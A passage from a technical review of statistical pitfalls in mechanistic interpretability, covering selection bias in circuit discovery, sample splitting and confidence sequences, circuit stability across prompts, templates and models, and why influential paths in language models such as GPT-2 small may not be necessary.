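In a real model, some heads do matter. Suppose the true effects are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 0.01, and each estimate has an error variance of 0.025, which is the figure for ten prompts in the example above (0.5²/10). The best guess at a head's true effect is then

expected true effect = estimate × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.025)

A head that scores 0.40 nats has an expected true effect of 0.11, and there is about a 1 in 11 chance that its true effect is zero or negative. With 100 prompts, the error variance falls to 0.0025, and a head with the same score has an expected true effect of 0.32.

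This correction, known as shrinkage, requires the scores of all the heads, including the rejected ones. The variance of these scores minus the error variance estimates the variance of the true effects. The formula also assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve. If a model has a few very important heads and many that do nothing, the formula will shrink the important heads' scores too much.

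Selection inflates estimates only slightly when the true effects are large compared with the noise. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated an analyst who picks the highest of many estimates and puts an ordinary 90% confidence interval around it. The interval contained the true value 0.85% of the time when no candidate had an effect, 78% of the time with a medium signal and 89% with a strong one. Selection noise is therefore unlikely to explain the large effects of the IOI name movers. It is a bigger concern for components near the cut-off, such as heads that contribute only 1% of the original score.

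### Other choices made on the same prompts

Besides choosing heads or edges, researchers may try several layers, token positions, thresholds, metrics and intervention strengths, then report the combination with the clearest result. Biau models an analysis with p yes-or-no choices that contribute equally to the error. Picking the best combination inflates the result by √(2p/π) standard errors. Ten choices give 1,024 possible analyses and an inflation of 2.5 standard errors, almost as much as picking the best of 144 independent heads.

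Choosing the circuit with one measure and reporting its effect with another reduces the inflation but does not always remove it. In Biau's model, the inflation is multiplied by the correlation between the errors of the two measures. Suppose a researcher picks the best of the 144 useless heads by path influence on 100 prompts, then measures its necessity by ablating it on the same prompts. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the measured necessity will be about 0.07 nats too high.

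Researchers also select the prompts. Before searching for circuits, *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, discarded the prompts that the model got wrong. This is a sensible way to study a behaviour, but accuracy on the remaining prompts starts at 100% and can only fall. If a model is right on half of all prompts, and a meaningless disturbance flips 5% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones, overall accuracy stays at 50%. On the filtered prompts, however, accuracy drops to 95%, which looks like a small causal effect.

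### Why more prompts cure only some errors

Averaging over more independent prompts reduces sampling noise, which in turn reduces the winner's curse. Better estimators can also help. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces CEAP, a search method that makes circuits more stable when researchers draw a new batch of prompts from the same distribution.

A systematic error stays the same size however many prompts a researcher uses. Attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 4.11, for example, because it uses a straight-line approximation, not because the sample is small. A researcher who scores fresh prompts with the same approximation will not detect the error. Zhang and Wang also compared attribution patching's overall ranking of heads with the ranking from measured effects, and found rank correlations (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) from 0.35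 to 0.72 across models and tasks.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* describes a similar problem in research that uses predictive models to choose policies. Of the papers it surveyed, 11 (21%) held out data to test the predictive model but then reported the training model's estimate for the chosen policy. Even fitting separate models on two halves of the data could leave spurious gains, because the second model also has errors. For circuits, a researcher can avoid this by running the actual intervention on the held-out prompts.

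### How other fields dealt with double use of data

Statisticians call it double dipping when someone uses the same data to choose a question and to answer it. Neufeld and colleagues trace concern about it to the 1940s and quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" in 1992.

Neuroscientists know this problem well because brain recordings offer so many places and times to test. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a treatment that leaves the average firing rate of a group of neurons unchanged. The researchers then group the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were quiet only by chance, so their activity would have risen anyway. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* gives the example of an early study in which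 the researchers chose their time windows after inspecting the recordings. Researchers often alternate between inspecting data and running tests for months, until they no longer know which came first.

Testing many locations also produces false positives. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, deliberately left uncorrected for the number of locations tested, found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights. Uncorrected tests on 300 film-review sentences found parts of the model's activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. A standard correction should remove these weak correlations, but several incompatible explanations may still fit a trained network equally well.

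Uddin and colleagues call it "validation circularity" to validate a circuit with the same ablations used to discover it, and they list this among the limitations of their own work.

### Splitting, cross-fitting and conditional inference

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, which means choosing the circuit on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another. Neufeld and colleagues explain that this works even if the search was informal and nobody recorded its steps. However, each stage has less data. In the invented example, dividing the 200 prompts equally raises the standard error of the final score from 0.035 to 0.05 nats and makes the search more likely to pick the wrong head.

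Cross-fitting recovers some of that loss. The researcher chooses a circuit on the first half and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments. Cross-fitting removed bias best when the treatments had similar effects, while the uncorrected estimate did best when the effects were far apart. But the two halves may yield different circuits, in which case the average describes how well the search procedure performs, not the effect of any one circuit.

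Conditional inference uses all the data both to choose the circuit and to score it, and corrects for the selection mathematically. The correction uses the distribution of the winning score across only those datasets in which the same candidate would win. For the best of several independent normal estimates, this is a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off.

Suppose the best head scores 0.20 nats with a standard error of 0.05. An ordinary 90% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.28. If the runner-up scored 0.10, the conditional interval is only slightly wider, from 0.10 to 0.28. If the runner-up scored 0.195, the conditional interval runs from about −1.30 to 0.22, because a narrow win provides very little information about the winner's true effect. The method also requires an exact description of the selection rule, which is hard to write down for a circuit search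 with many steps. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) presents a way to automate that work for some algorithms.

A researcher can instead use the Bonferroni correction, which widens every interval by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. Neufeld and colleagues tested it on simulated data with one real effect among many null ones. The corrected 90% intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when that candidate was the wrong one.

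### Intervals that allow for repeated looking

Researchers often check results while an experiment is running and stop when the evidence looks convincing. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. If researchers keep recomputing it as data arrive, it will eventually exclude the true value.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a statistical tool called a confidence sequence to this problem. The researcher first declares which prompts the claim covers, which interventions it covers and how to score each result between 0 and 1. The target θ is the average score over those prompts and interventions. The method then produces an interval Cₙ after every n tests, with the guarantee

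P(θ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can look at the results at any time and stop for any reason. The simplest version divides the 5% error allowance among all possible sample sizes, which makes the intervals wide. After 2,000 tests, the margin is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for a similar interval designed for a single look.

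A second version is based on betting. For each possible value of θ, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value as the scores arrive. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval contains every value for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. When scores vary little, the gambler reaches 20 units quickly for false values, and the interval becomes narrow.

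The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. They still draw a fixed share of tests from the declared distribution and give less weight to oversampled interventions, so the average still estimates θ. This did not save time in Asiaee's experiments, where plain random sampling needed the fewest tests at the median in both matched comparisons.

Asiaee tested IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small by restoring their clean activations in corrupted runs. The circuits recovered 96–97% of the clean behaviour on average, with a margin of about ±0.005 after 2,000 tests using the betting version. Establishing a recovery of at least 90% took 102 tests for the 13-head circuit and 110 for the 3-head circuit. These estimates are precise, but they measure how well a circuit restores the behaviour, not whether the behaviour fails without it. Because the 3-head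 circuit scores almost as well as the 13-head circuit, the score also provides little evidence for including the other ten heads.

In a separate check on a small image classifier, Asiaee looked at the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 runs. How often one simplified version of the classifier matched the original depended heavily on the declared interventions. The two matched on 99% of tests when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%.

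The guarantee covers only one quantity chosen in advance, and it requires independent prompts from the declared distribution and scores that stay within fixed limits. Asiaee notes that someone who scans many circuits and reports the best still needs a correction, such as Bonferroni. For the simple version after 2,000 tests, correcting for 144 heads widens the margin only from 0.070 to 0.078.

### What a split has to keep apart

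A held-out set removes selection bias only if its errors are independent of those in the discovery set, and prompts built from the same template, name or question can share errors. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the mistake of treating related measurements as independent. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of papers made this mistake and another 36% may have.

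In the example with 144 useless heads, suppose the 100 prompts come from ten templates, and half of the variance in each head's effect comes from the template. The true standard error is then 0.12 nats, not 0.05, and the best head has an expected score of 0.31. It would still score about 0.28 on new prompts from the same ten templates, although its average effect across all templates is zero. Detecting this would require testing on new templates. Different templates can activate different circuits, so the 0.28 is a real effect on those ten templates, but it does not support a claim about the behaviour in general.

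Researchers therefore need to split prompts by the features they share. Some of the search prompts in *Failure by Interference* used three-digit numbers that did not appear in the test prompts. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which studies how hints in a question change a model's answer, scored its circuits on items outside the set used to find them. Those items can still contain the same kind of hint as the search set, so leaving out a whole kind of hint is a stricter test. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, the same two heads in a Llama model ranked highest whichever kind was left out.

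Even a clean held-out set becomes another discovery set if researchers use it for tuning. If someone tries 20 variants of a circuit that have no real effect on the same 100 held-out prompts and reports the best score, the expected value of that score is 0.09 nats when the errors are independent.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses software to guard against this. The researchers split 2,116 questions into 202 for development, 298 for a trial run and 1,616 for the final test, and fixed the analysis before looking at the test questions. Their program runs the final test only on an explicit command, blocks repeats of completed runs and locks the test after three runs specified in advance.

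## Whether a circuit found on some prompts holds on others

Testing a circuit on fresh prompts removes the bias that comes from choosing and scoring it on the same data. How far a good result generalizes depends on how those prompts differ from the ones used to find the circuit. Researchers use "held-out" for at least five kinds of test, illustrated here with IOI.

| What changes | Example | What a good result supports |
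|---|---|---|
| The draw | New names in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | The effect is not an accident of the sample |
| The vocabulary | Rare names instead of common ones | The circuit does not depend on familiar words |
| The template | "John had a drink he wanted to share with Mary, so John gave it to" | The circuit serves the task, not one form of sentence |
| The task | Adding two numbers | The components do something general |
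| The model | The same sentences in a model trained from a different random start | Models tend to learn this mechanism |

Good results in the first three rows strengthen the claim that a circuit produces a behaviour. The last two rows need a different reading. If ablating the IOI circuit also ruins the model's performance on addition, the circuit explains less about IOI than it seemed to. In a separately trained model, head 9.9 probably does something different, so only the roles and the order of the steps can carry over, not the list of heads.

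### New draws from the same source

Méloux and colleagues measured exact patching effects in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An edge with an average effect of 1 might therefore have an effect of 0.5 on one prompt and 1.5 on the next, and its EAP score on a single prompt could easily have the wrong sign.

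To see what this variation does to whole circuits, they made 100 bootstrap datasets. Each one is a random draw from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the old one. A typical resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. They reran the search on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

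J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Across the three tasks and three models in the experiment, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges each have this index when they share 72 edges, because together they contain 128 distinct edges and 72/128 is about 0.56.

The average was higher for circuits from newly generated datasets (0.790) and from paraphrased prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than individual edges are to sampling noise. The comparison is too uneven to establish that. A new dataset from the same generator should differ from the old one about as much as two resamples do, so something other than sampling noise probably contributes to the gap. The paraphrasing average also excludes subject–verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple to paraphrase.

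They propose calling a circuit stable only if its average index over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. For circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 89% of their edges. They describe the 0.8 threshold as tentative. Their own bootstrap circuits fall well below it on average, and the circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small.

This kind of threshold tests whether a search keeps returning the same edges. It gives every edge equal weight, as they acknowledge, so a circuit can fail even if its central edges stay the same and only peripheral ones change. It also doesn't test whether two circuits with different edges perform the same function.

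### New words

Makou and colleagues addressed that question by varying only how common the words in a prompt were. In their copying task, the model sees five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training text of Pythia, a family of open models, and matched the bands for word length. In a fifth condition, they sampled words according to their natural frequency.

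They ran ACDC on three separate draws of prompts for each condition in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. Each search used 1,050 prompts, and the tests used another 225. In the table, overlap is the average Jaccard index.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
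| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But repeat searches on the same band disagreed almost as much, so this difference is weak evidence that rare and common words have their own circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three searches on a band. When Makou and colleagues tested these circuits on one another's prompts, the circuits kept 99–102% of their accuracy. All five same-band overlap averages are below 0.8, so a standard based only on edge overlap would have cast doubt on circuits that behaved almost identically.

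The circuits behave alike because they share a core of edges. In the four larger models, the edges that ACDC selected in at least three of the five conditions performed nearly as well as the full circuits. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict, and in the 1.4B model the resulting smaller core kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

Makou and colleagues also tested necessity on the held-out prompts by replacing the signals on each circuit's edges with their corrupted values and leaving all other edges alone. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 1 in 225 for the other six. This is strong evidence that the circuits are necessary for new prompts of the same kind. However, 15 different lists of edges passed the test in each model, presumably because removing any one list also removes the core. A circuit can therefore be necessary as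 a whole even if the model could do without many of its edges.

Source-level scoring, which keeps all outgoing edges of a circuit's components, is a looser test and would have hidden much of this. Across the models, the core common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99 at source level, compared with 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level. Source-level scoring can make an incomplete core look nearly complete, and it cannot distinguish two circuits that use different edges from the same components.

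Circuits also transferred less well from common words to rare words than in the other direction. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. The full model scored at least 92.9% on every band. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. They may well be right that the mechanism is the same, but a researcher who had only the common-word circuit would still have an incomplete account of how the model copies rare words.

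Finding no separate mechanisms means little unless the method can detect them when they exist. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue told the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other told it to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an average overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeat searches on one rule, and the edges particular to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore separate mechanisms as different as copying and recall, but two similar mechanisms in a larger model would be harder to distinguish.

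A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found that circuits transferred between bands. Only Pythia-410M's circuits had a reliable advantage on their own band, of 1.9 percentage points. Ablating the circuits reduced accuracy to below 1% on a choice between "is" and "are", where a model that had lost track of the subject would score about 50% by guessing. Something was therefore pushing the model towards the wrong verb, perhaps the patched signal or a noun of the opposite number between the subject and verb.

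Word frequency did have one effect inside the models. On the copying task, the prediction settled earlier for common words (61–72% of the way through the layers) than for rare ones (78–90%). The same circuit can evidently produce its result in earlier or later layers depending on the word.

### Why different edges need not mean a different mechanism

A circuit search keeps or removes each edge, and each decision affects the next. In Pythia-160M, Makou and colleagues had ACDC remove an edge if doing so changed the KL divergence by less than about 0.00063. Suppose two heads, A and B, carry the same signal and either is enough. On one sample of prompts, removing A's edge changes the KL divergence by 0.0006, so ACDC removes it and then keeps B, which now carries the signal alone. On a second sample, the change is 0.0007, so ACDC keeps A and then removes B. The two searches select different heads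 in the same model.

Many of the edges that looked specific to a frequency band were marginal. Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by EAP-IG and found that 59–84% of the band-specific ones ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size. Only 1–2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three searches on their own band.

Two circuits that each reproduce a behaviour may rely on the same core, so finding both does not prove that the model has two independent routes. To establish independence, a researcher would have to ablate each circuit separately and check that the other still worked.

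The same components can also perform different computations on different prompts. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced how three models perform IOI, one prompt at a time. They found that the same name mover head could carry entirely different internal signals in different sentence templates while keeping its general role.

A researcher can compare computations more directly by moving an activation from one prompt into another. Makou and colleagues did this with the residual stream at the last position of their copying prompts. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But the swap worked best at a late layer in every model, where the stream may already contain a nearly finished answer. The result shows that rare and common words have compatible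 representations at that layer, and is weaker evidence about how the model reached the answer.

Testing whether an activation carries a computation requires prompts that use different operations. Suppose a researcher takes an activation from "3 + 5 =" and puts it into "7 × 2 =". If the output stays at 14, the activation had no effect. If it becomes 8, the activation carried the old answer. Only an output of 9, the sum of the new numbers, would suggest that it carried the addition operation. An activation may be necessary on its own prompt, and restore the right answer there after damage, without producing 9 on the second prompt.

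### New templates

Changing the form of a sentence can affect a circuit much more than changing its words. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts from a mixture of templates, instead of averaging across prompts, and compared the circuits in pairs. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups.

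In one pair of agreement prompts, a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" favoured the wrong verb when researchers applied it to "The teachers the parent". The circuits for the two prompts had 712 and 754 edges and shared only 164, a Jaccard index of 0.126. Transfer worked fairly well in the other direction. On the "senators" prompt, the full model scored 0.353, the prompt's own circuit scored 0.336 and the circuit from the "teachers" prompt scored 0.257.

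These two prompts are both labelled agreement, but they require different computations. In the first, information about "senators" has to reach a verb seven words later. In the second, the next verb agrees with "parent", the last word of the prompt. The model unsurprisingly handles them differently, and agreement may be too broad a category for one circuit to explain.

The researchers are more pessimistic. Because a person could handle all these sentences with a single rule, the researchers take the different circuits as a sign that the model has learned redundant algorithms. They argue that, because a task has practically unlimited templates, a comprehensive circuit for it may be unattainable, and editing a circuit found on some templates may have unpredictable effects on others.

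The warning about unseen templates is sound, but unlimited templates may not require unlimited circuits. The agreement templates in GPT-2 small formed two groups, and Franco and colleagues likewise found that IOI prompts cluster into families, according to Makou and colleagues. If new templates kept falling into existing groups, a researcher would have some reason to expect the next one to do the same.

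Some circuits also hold when the prompt format changes. Makou and colleagues removed the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts they used with Pythia-160M. The original circuit scored 88.9% on the shorter prompts, about the same as the full model's 88.4%. A new search on the shorter prompts produced a circuit whose overlap with the original was only 0.539, so comparing structure alone would again have been misleading. They also cite a 2024 study by Ferrando and Costa-jussà that found consistent agreement circuits for English and Spanish in Gemma 2B, including a shared internal direction for singular and plural. But they also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the published IOI circuit can fail systematically on some harmless inputs.

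Researchers have also trained models with few non-zero weights, hoping to get simpler circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tested whether these sparse models use one circuit for all templates. In models for Python code, the task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Average overlap between templates was 0.306 in a model with 14.8 million non-zero weights and 0.342 in one with 0.9 million. Overlap was about 0.37 in two ordinary models, so the sparse models did no better. Overlap between different tasks also rose with sparsity, which suggests that some components were simply being used for more tasks.

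### What an average over prompts can hide

Suppose 60% of the discovery prompts follow template A, for which the model uses one circuit, and 40% follow template B, for which it uses another. Every edge has an effect of 1 on the prompts where the model uses it and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over all the discovery prompts, the effect is 0.6 for edges in the first circuit and 0.4 for edges in the second, so a cut-off of 0.5 keeps only the first circuit. Ablating that circuit reduces accuracy from 100% to 40%.

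The circuit is indispensable for A and irrelevant to B, but the result makes it look as if it matters a good deal for the task in general. On a held-out set of only B, its causal necessity is zero, even though the measurements on the discovery set were correct.

Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 keeps both circuits. The combined circuit passes tests of faithfulness and necessity on every prompt, but it describes two mechanisms as if they were one.

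Makou and colleagues checked for a hidden split of this kind by comparing results on individual prompts. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits gave the same result, right or wrong, on 78–93% of prompts. Pairs from different frequency bands agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same band, so the averages did not hide a division between rare and common words.

Scores for individual prompts can mislead in a different way if they are ratios. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses a measure called unfaithfulness, which is zero when the circuit matches the model:

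unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's change in score) / (model's change in score)|

Both changes are measured between the clean and corrupted prompts. If the model's change is 1 and the circuit's is 1.2, unfaithfulness is 0.2. If the model's change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the gap is still 0.2, but unfaithfulness is 20.

The researchers found values this extreme in GPT-2 small even when each prompt had its own circuit. They occurred mostly on prompts where the model's change was close to zero, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. A wide spread of ratios therefore does not establish that a model uses several mechanisms. Testing whether circuits from different prompts overlap, and above all whether they work on one another's prompts, is more informative.

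### Recurrence within a task and overlap between tasks

A circuit that recurs across prompts might still consist of components that the model needs for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined both recurrence and task specificity in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included IOI, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they built a circuit from the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these single-prompt circuits.

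They then ablated the circuits and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. A circuit is specific to its task to the extent that the task loses more accuracy without it than without another task's circuit. They repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons as the units, and with a second attribution method, relevance patching (RelP).

| Units and method | Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost without the task's own circuit |
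|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP layers recurred reliably, but largely because every task used the same MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own, so high recurrence within a task is little evidence that a circuit explains that task.

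The search method affected the circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Agreement between circuits from the same method may therefore reflect that method's tendency to select certain components, such as MLP layers.

Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. For most tasks, this hurt other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained the components. The exception was addition, where the ablation removed 95% of accuracy on that task and 25% on the others. A circuit of whole heads and layers can therefore be fairly specific in some cases.

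Neuron circuits were more specific, but very few neurons recurred across prompts. Different prompts might use different mechanisms, or they might use interchangeable neurons that fall above the cut-off on one prompt and below it on another. The recurrence figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because circuits that share few neurons could still work on one another's prompts, as the Pythia circuits did.

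The neurons in the IOI neuron circuit had high attribution scores on at least half of the discovery prompts, but ablating them left accuracy on the test prompts unchanged. A circuit can therefore have consistently high estimated influence on the prompts used to find it and still be almost unnecessary on held-out prompts.

In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into a large set of rarely active parts. These features are more interpretable than neurons, but the feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

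### Other trained models

Testing a circuit in a separately trained model requires a description of what the circuit's components do, so that researchers can find the corresponding ones. For example, they can search any transformer for heads with the attention pattern of an induction head.

Makou and colleagues classified heads in this way and found that, in all four Pythia models above 70M parameters, heads with the induction pattern were concentrated in the core that every frequency condition shared. In the largest model, all 25 were in the core. This supports a general account of copying across several model sizes, even though the individual edges were unstable. Makou and colleagues also cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed the IOI circuit through training and across Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the algorithm stayed stable while some of the components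 implementing it changed.

Models with the same architecture and training task can differ in how their components are organized. Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on the copying and recall rules, changing only the random seed. Seven learned both rules, and of those, six passed the test for separate groups of components and one did not.

Results from several models also need separate analysis before they are pooled. Across the five Pythia models, the share of a circuit's edges common to all conditions correlated at 0.96 with the circuit's relative size, but within individual models the correlation averaged 0.01. The apparent relationship came from differences between the models, so it would not help predict how circuits vary within one of them.

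## Why an influential path may not be necessary

A path may be unnecessary for a model's behaviour even if it has a large influence on every prompt and researchers have measured that influence without error. Collecting more data does not remove this difference between influence and necessity, because the difference comes from how the model's paths combine.

### Two routes joined by OR or by AND

Suppose two routes, A and B, each carry a signal of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. If the output is y = max(A, B), a logical OR, one active route is enough to make the output 1. If the output is y = min(A, B), a logical AND, both routes must be active. In the table, restoring a route means patching its clean value into the corrupted run, and removing a route means patching its corrupted value into the clean run.

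| Experiment | y = max(A, B) | y = min(A, B) | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, no patch | 1 | 1 | |
| Corrupted run, no patch | 0 | 0 | |
| Restore one route | 1 | 0 | That route is sufficient by itself |
| Restore both routes | 1 | 1 | The pair is sufficient |
| Remove one route | 1 | 0 | That route is necessary |
| Remove both routes | 0 | 0 | The pair is necessary |

Under OR, a researcher who restores A, recovers the full effect and concludes that the model needs A has tested sufficiency but claimed necessity.

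Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns among the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI. They ran each search method twice, once removing signals and once restoring them. They labelled an edge AND if only the removal search found it, OR if only the restoration search found it, and ADDER if both did, meaning its contribution simply adds to the others. They then removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but the labelling partly guarantees this, because a removal search tends to keep any edge whose loss does serious damage.

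One of their small examples shows how a search for a compact circuit can lead to a failed necessity test. Let B₁ = A₁ AND A₂, let B₂ = A₃ OR A₄, and let the output be B₁ + B₂, which is 2 on the clean prompt. The circuit A₁, A₂, A₃ is perfectly faithful because it produces the full 2 by itself, so a search that rewards small circuits will drop A₄. But if a researcher removes A₁, A₂ and A₃ from the full model, A₄ keeps B₂ active and the output is 1, half its original value.

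*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that if two sets of edges with little overlap make nearly the same contribution to the output, each set is a faithful circuit for the task. The proof assumes that the model is approximately linear and that two such sets exist, so it does not show whether a particular model has them. Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical result that gives one reason to expect such redundancy. When data have a hierarchical structure, gradient descent tends to spread predictive power over several components, which can then compensate for one another.

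### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long argued about such cases. In David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) points out that most interpretability experiments rely on this theory and share its difficulties.

In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so its breaking depends on neither throw. This is overdetermination, and it matches y = max(A, B). In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed.

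Path patching gives different results in the two cases. Suppose a researcher cuts A's signal to the output in the clean run and holds B at its clean value. Under overdetermination, B is already active, so the output does not change. Under preemption, B's clean value is 0, so the output disappears and returns only if the researcher lets B recompute. Under preemption, a path can therefore be influential in both the clean and the corrupted run without being necessary.

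Mueller notes that preemption is also easier to discover, because a researcher can ablate the known components and see which others become important. Overdetermination gives the researcher no known components to start from, and finding it may require a search over sets of components. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel contributions usually add up, in which case removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found several circuits writing the same answer token at once in Llama-2 7B. Those circuits would overdetermine the answer only if one of them were enough to produce it.

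Mueller also warns that dependence need not be transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, an early component in a network may drive a later one that drives the output, yet removing the early one may leave the output unchanged. Testing each edge of a path separately therefore does not establish that the output depends on the path's first component.

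### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known case of preemption is in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues measured a 5% drop after removing all three name movers. For the same removal, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift of 0.28 from an original 2.57, or 11%. Removing the eight backup name movers as well caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

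McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported similar compensation in another model, Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues later traced part of such compensation in GPT-2 small to a head that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. If an ablation weakens the prediction, the head suppresses it less, which offsets part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found late MLP neurons that behave similarly. They attributed another part of the repair to normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream, and concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

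Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that compensate for an ablation already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that the ablation weakens this opposition. Suppose a head adds 5 units to the logit difference, a counterweight subtracts 40% of what the head adds, and the rest of the model supplies 0.5. The logit difference is then 5 − 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. If a researcher cuts the head's path to the output and holds the counterweight at −2, the logit difference falls by 5. If the researcher ablates the head and lets the counterweight recompute, it falls by only 3. The path's influence is therefore larger than its necessity, even though the model has no second route to the answer.

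To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues used four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a series of doses, λ, between their value on a statement (λ = +1) and their value on its opposite (λ = −1). A backup that switches on only after the signal has gone should stay flat and then rise. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

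contribution of a later unit = own + γλ

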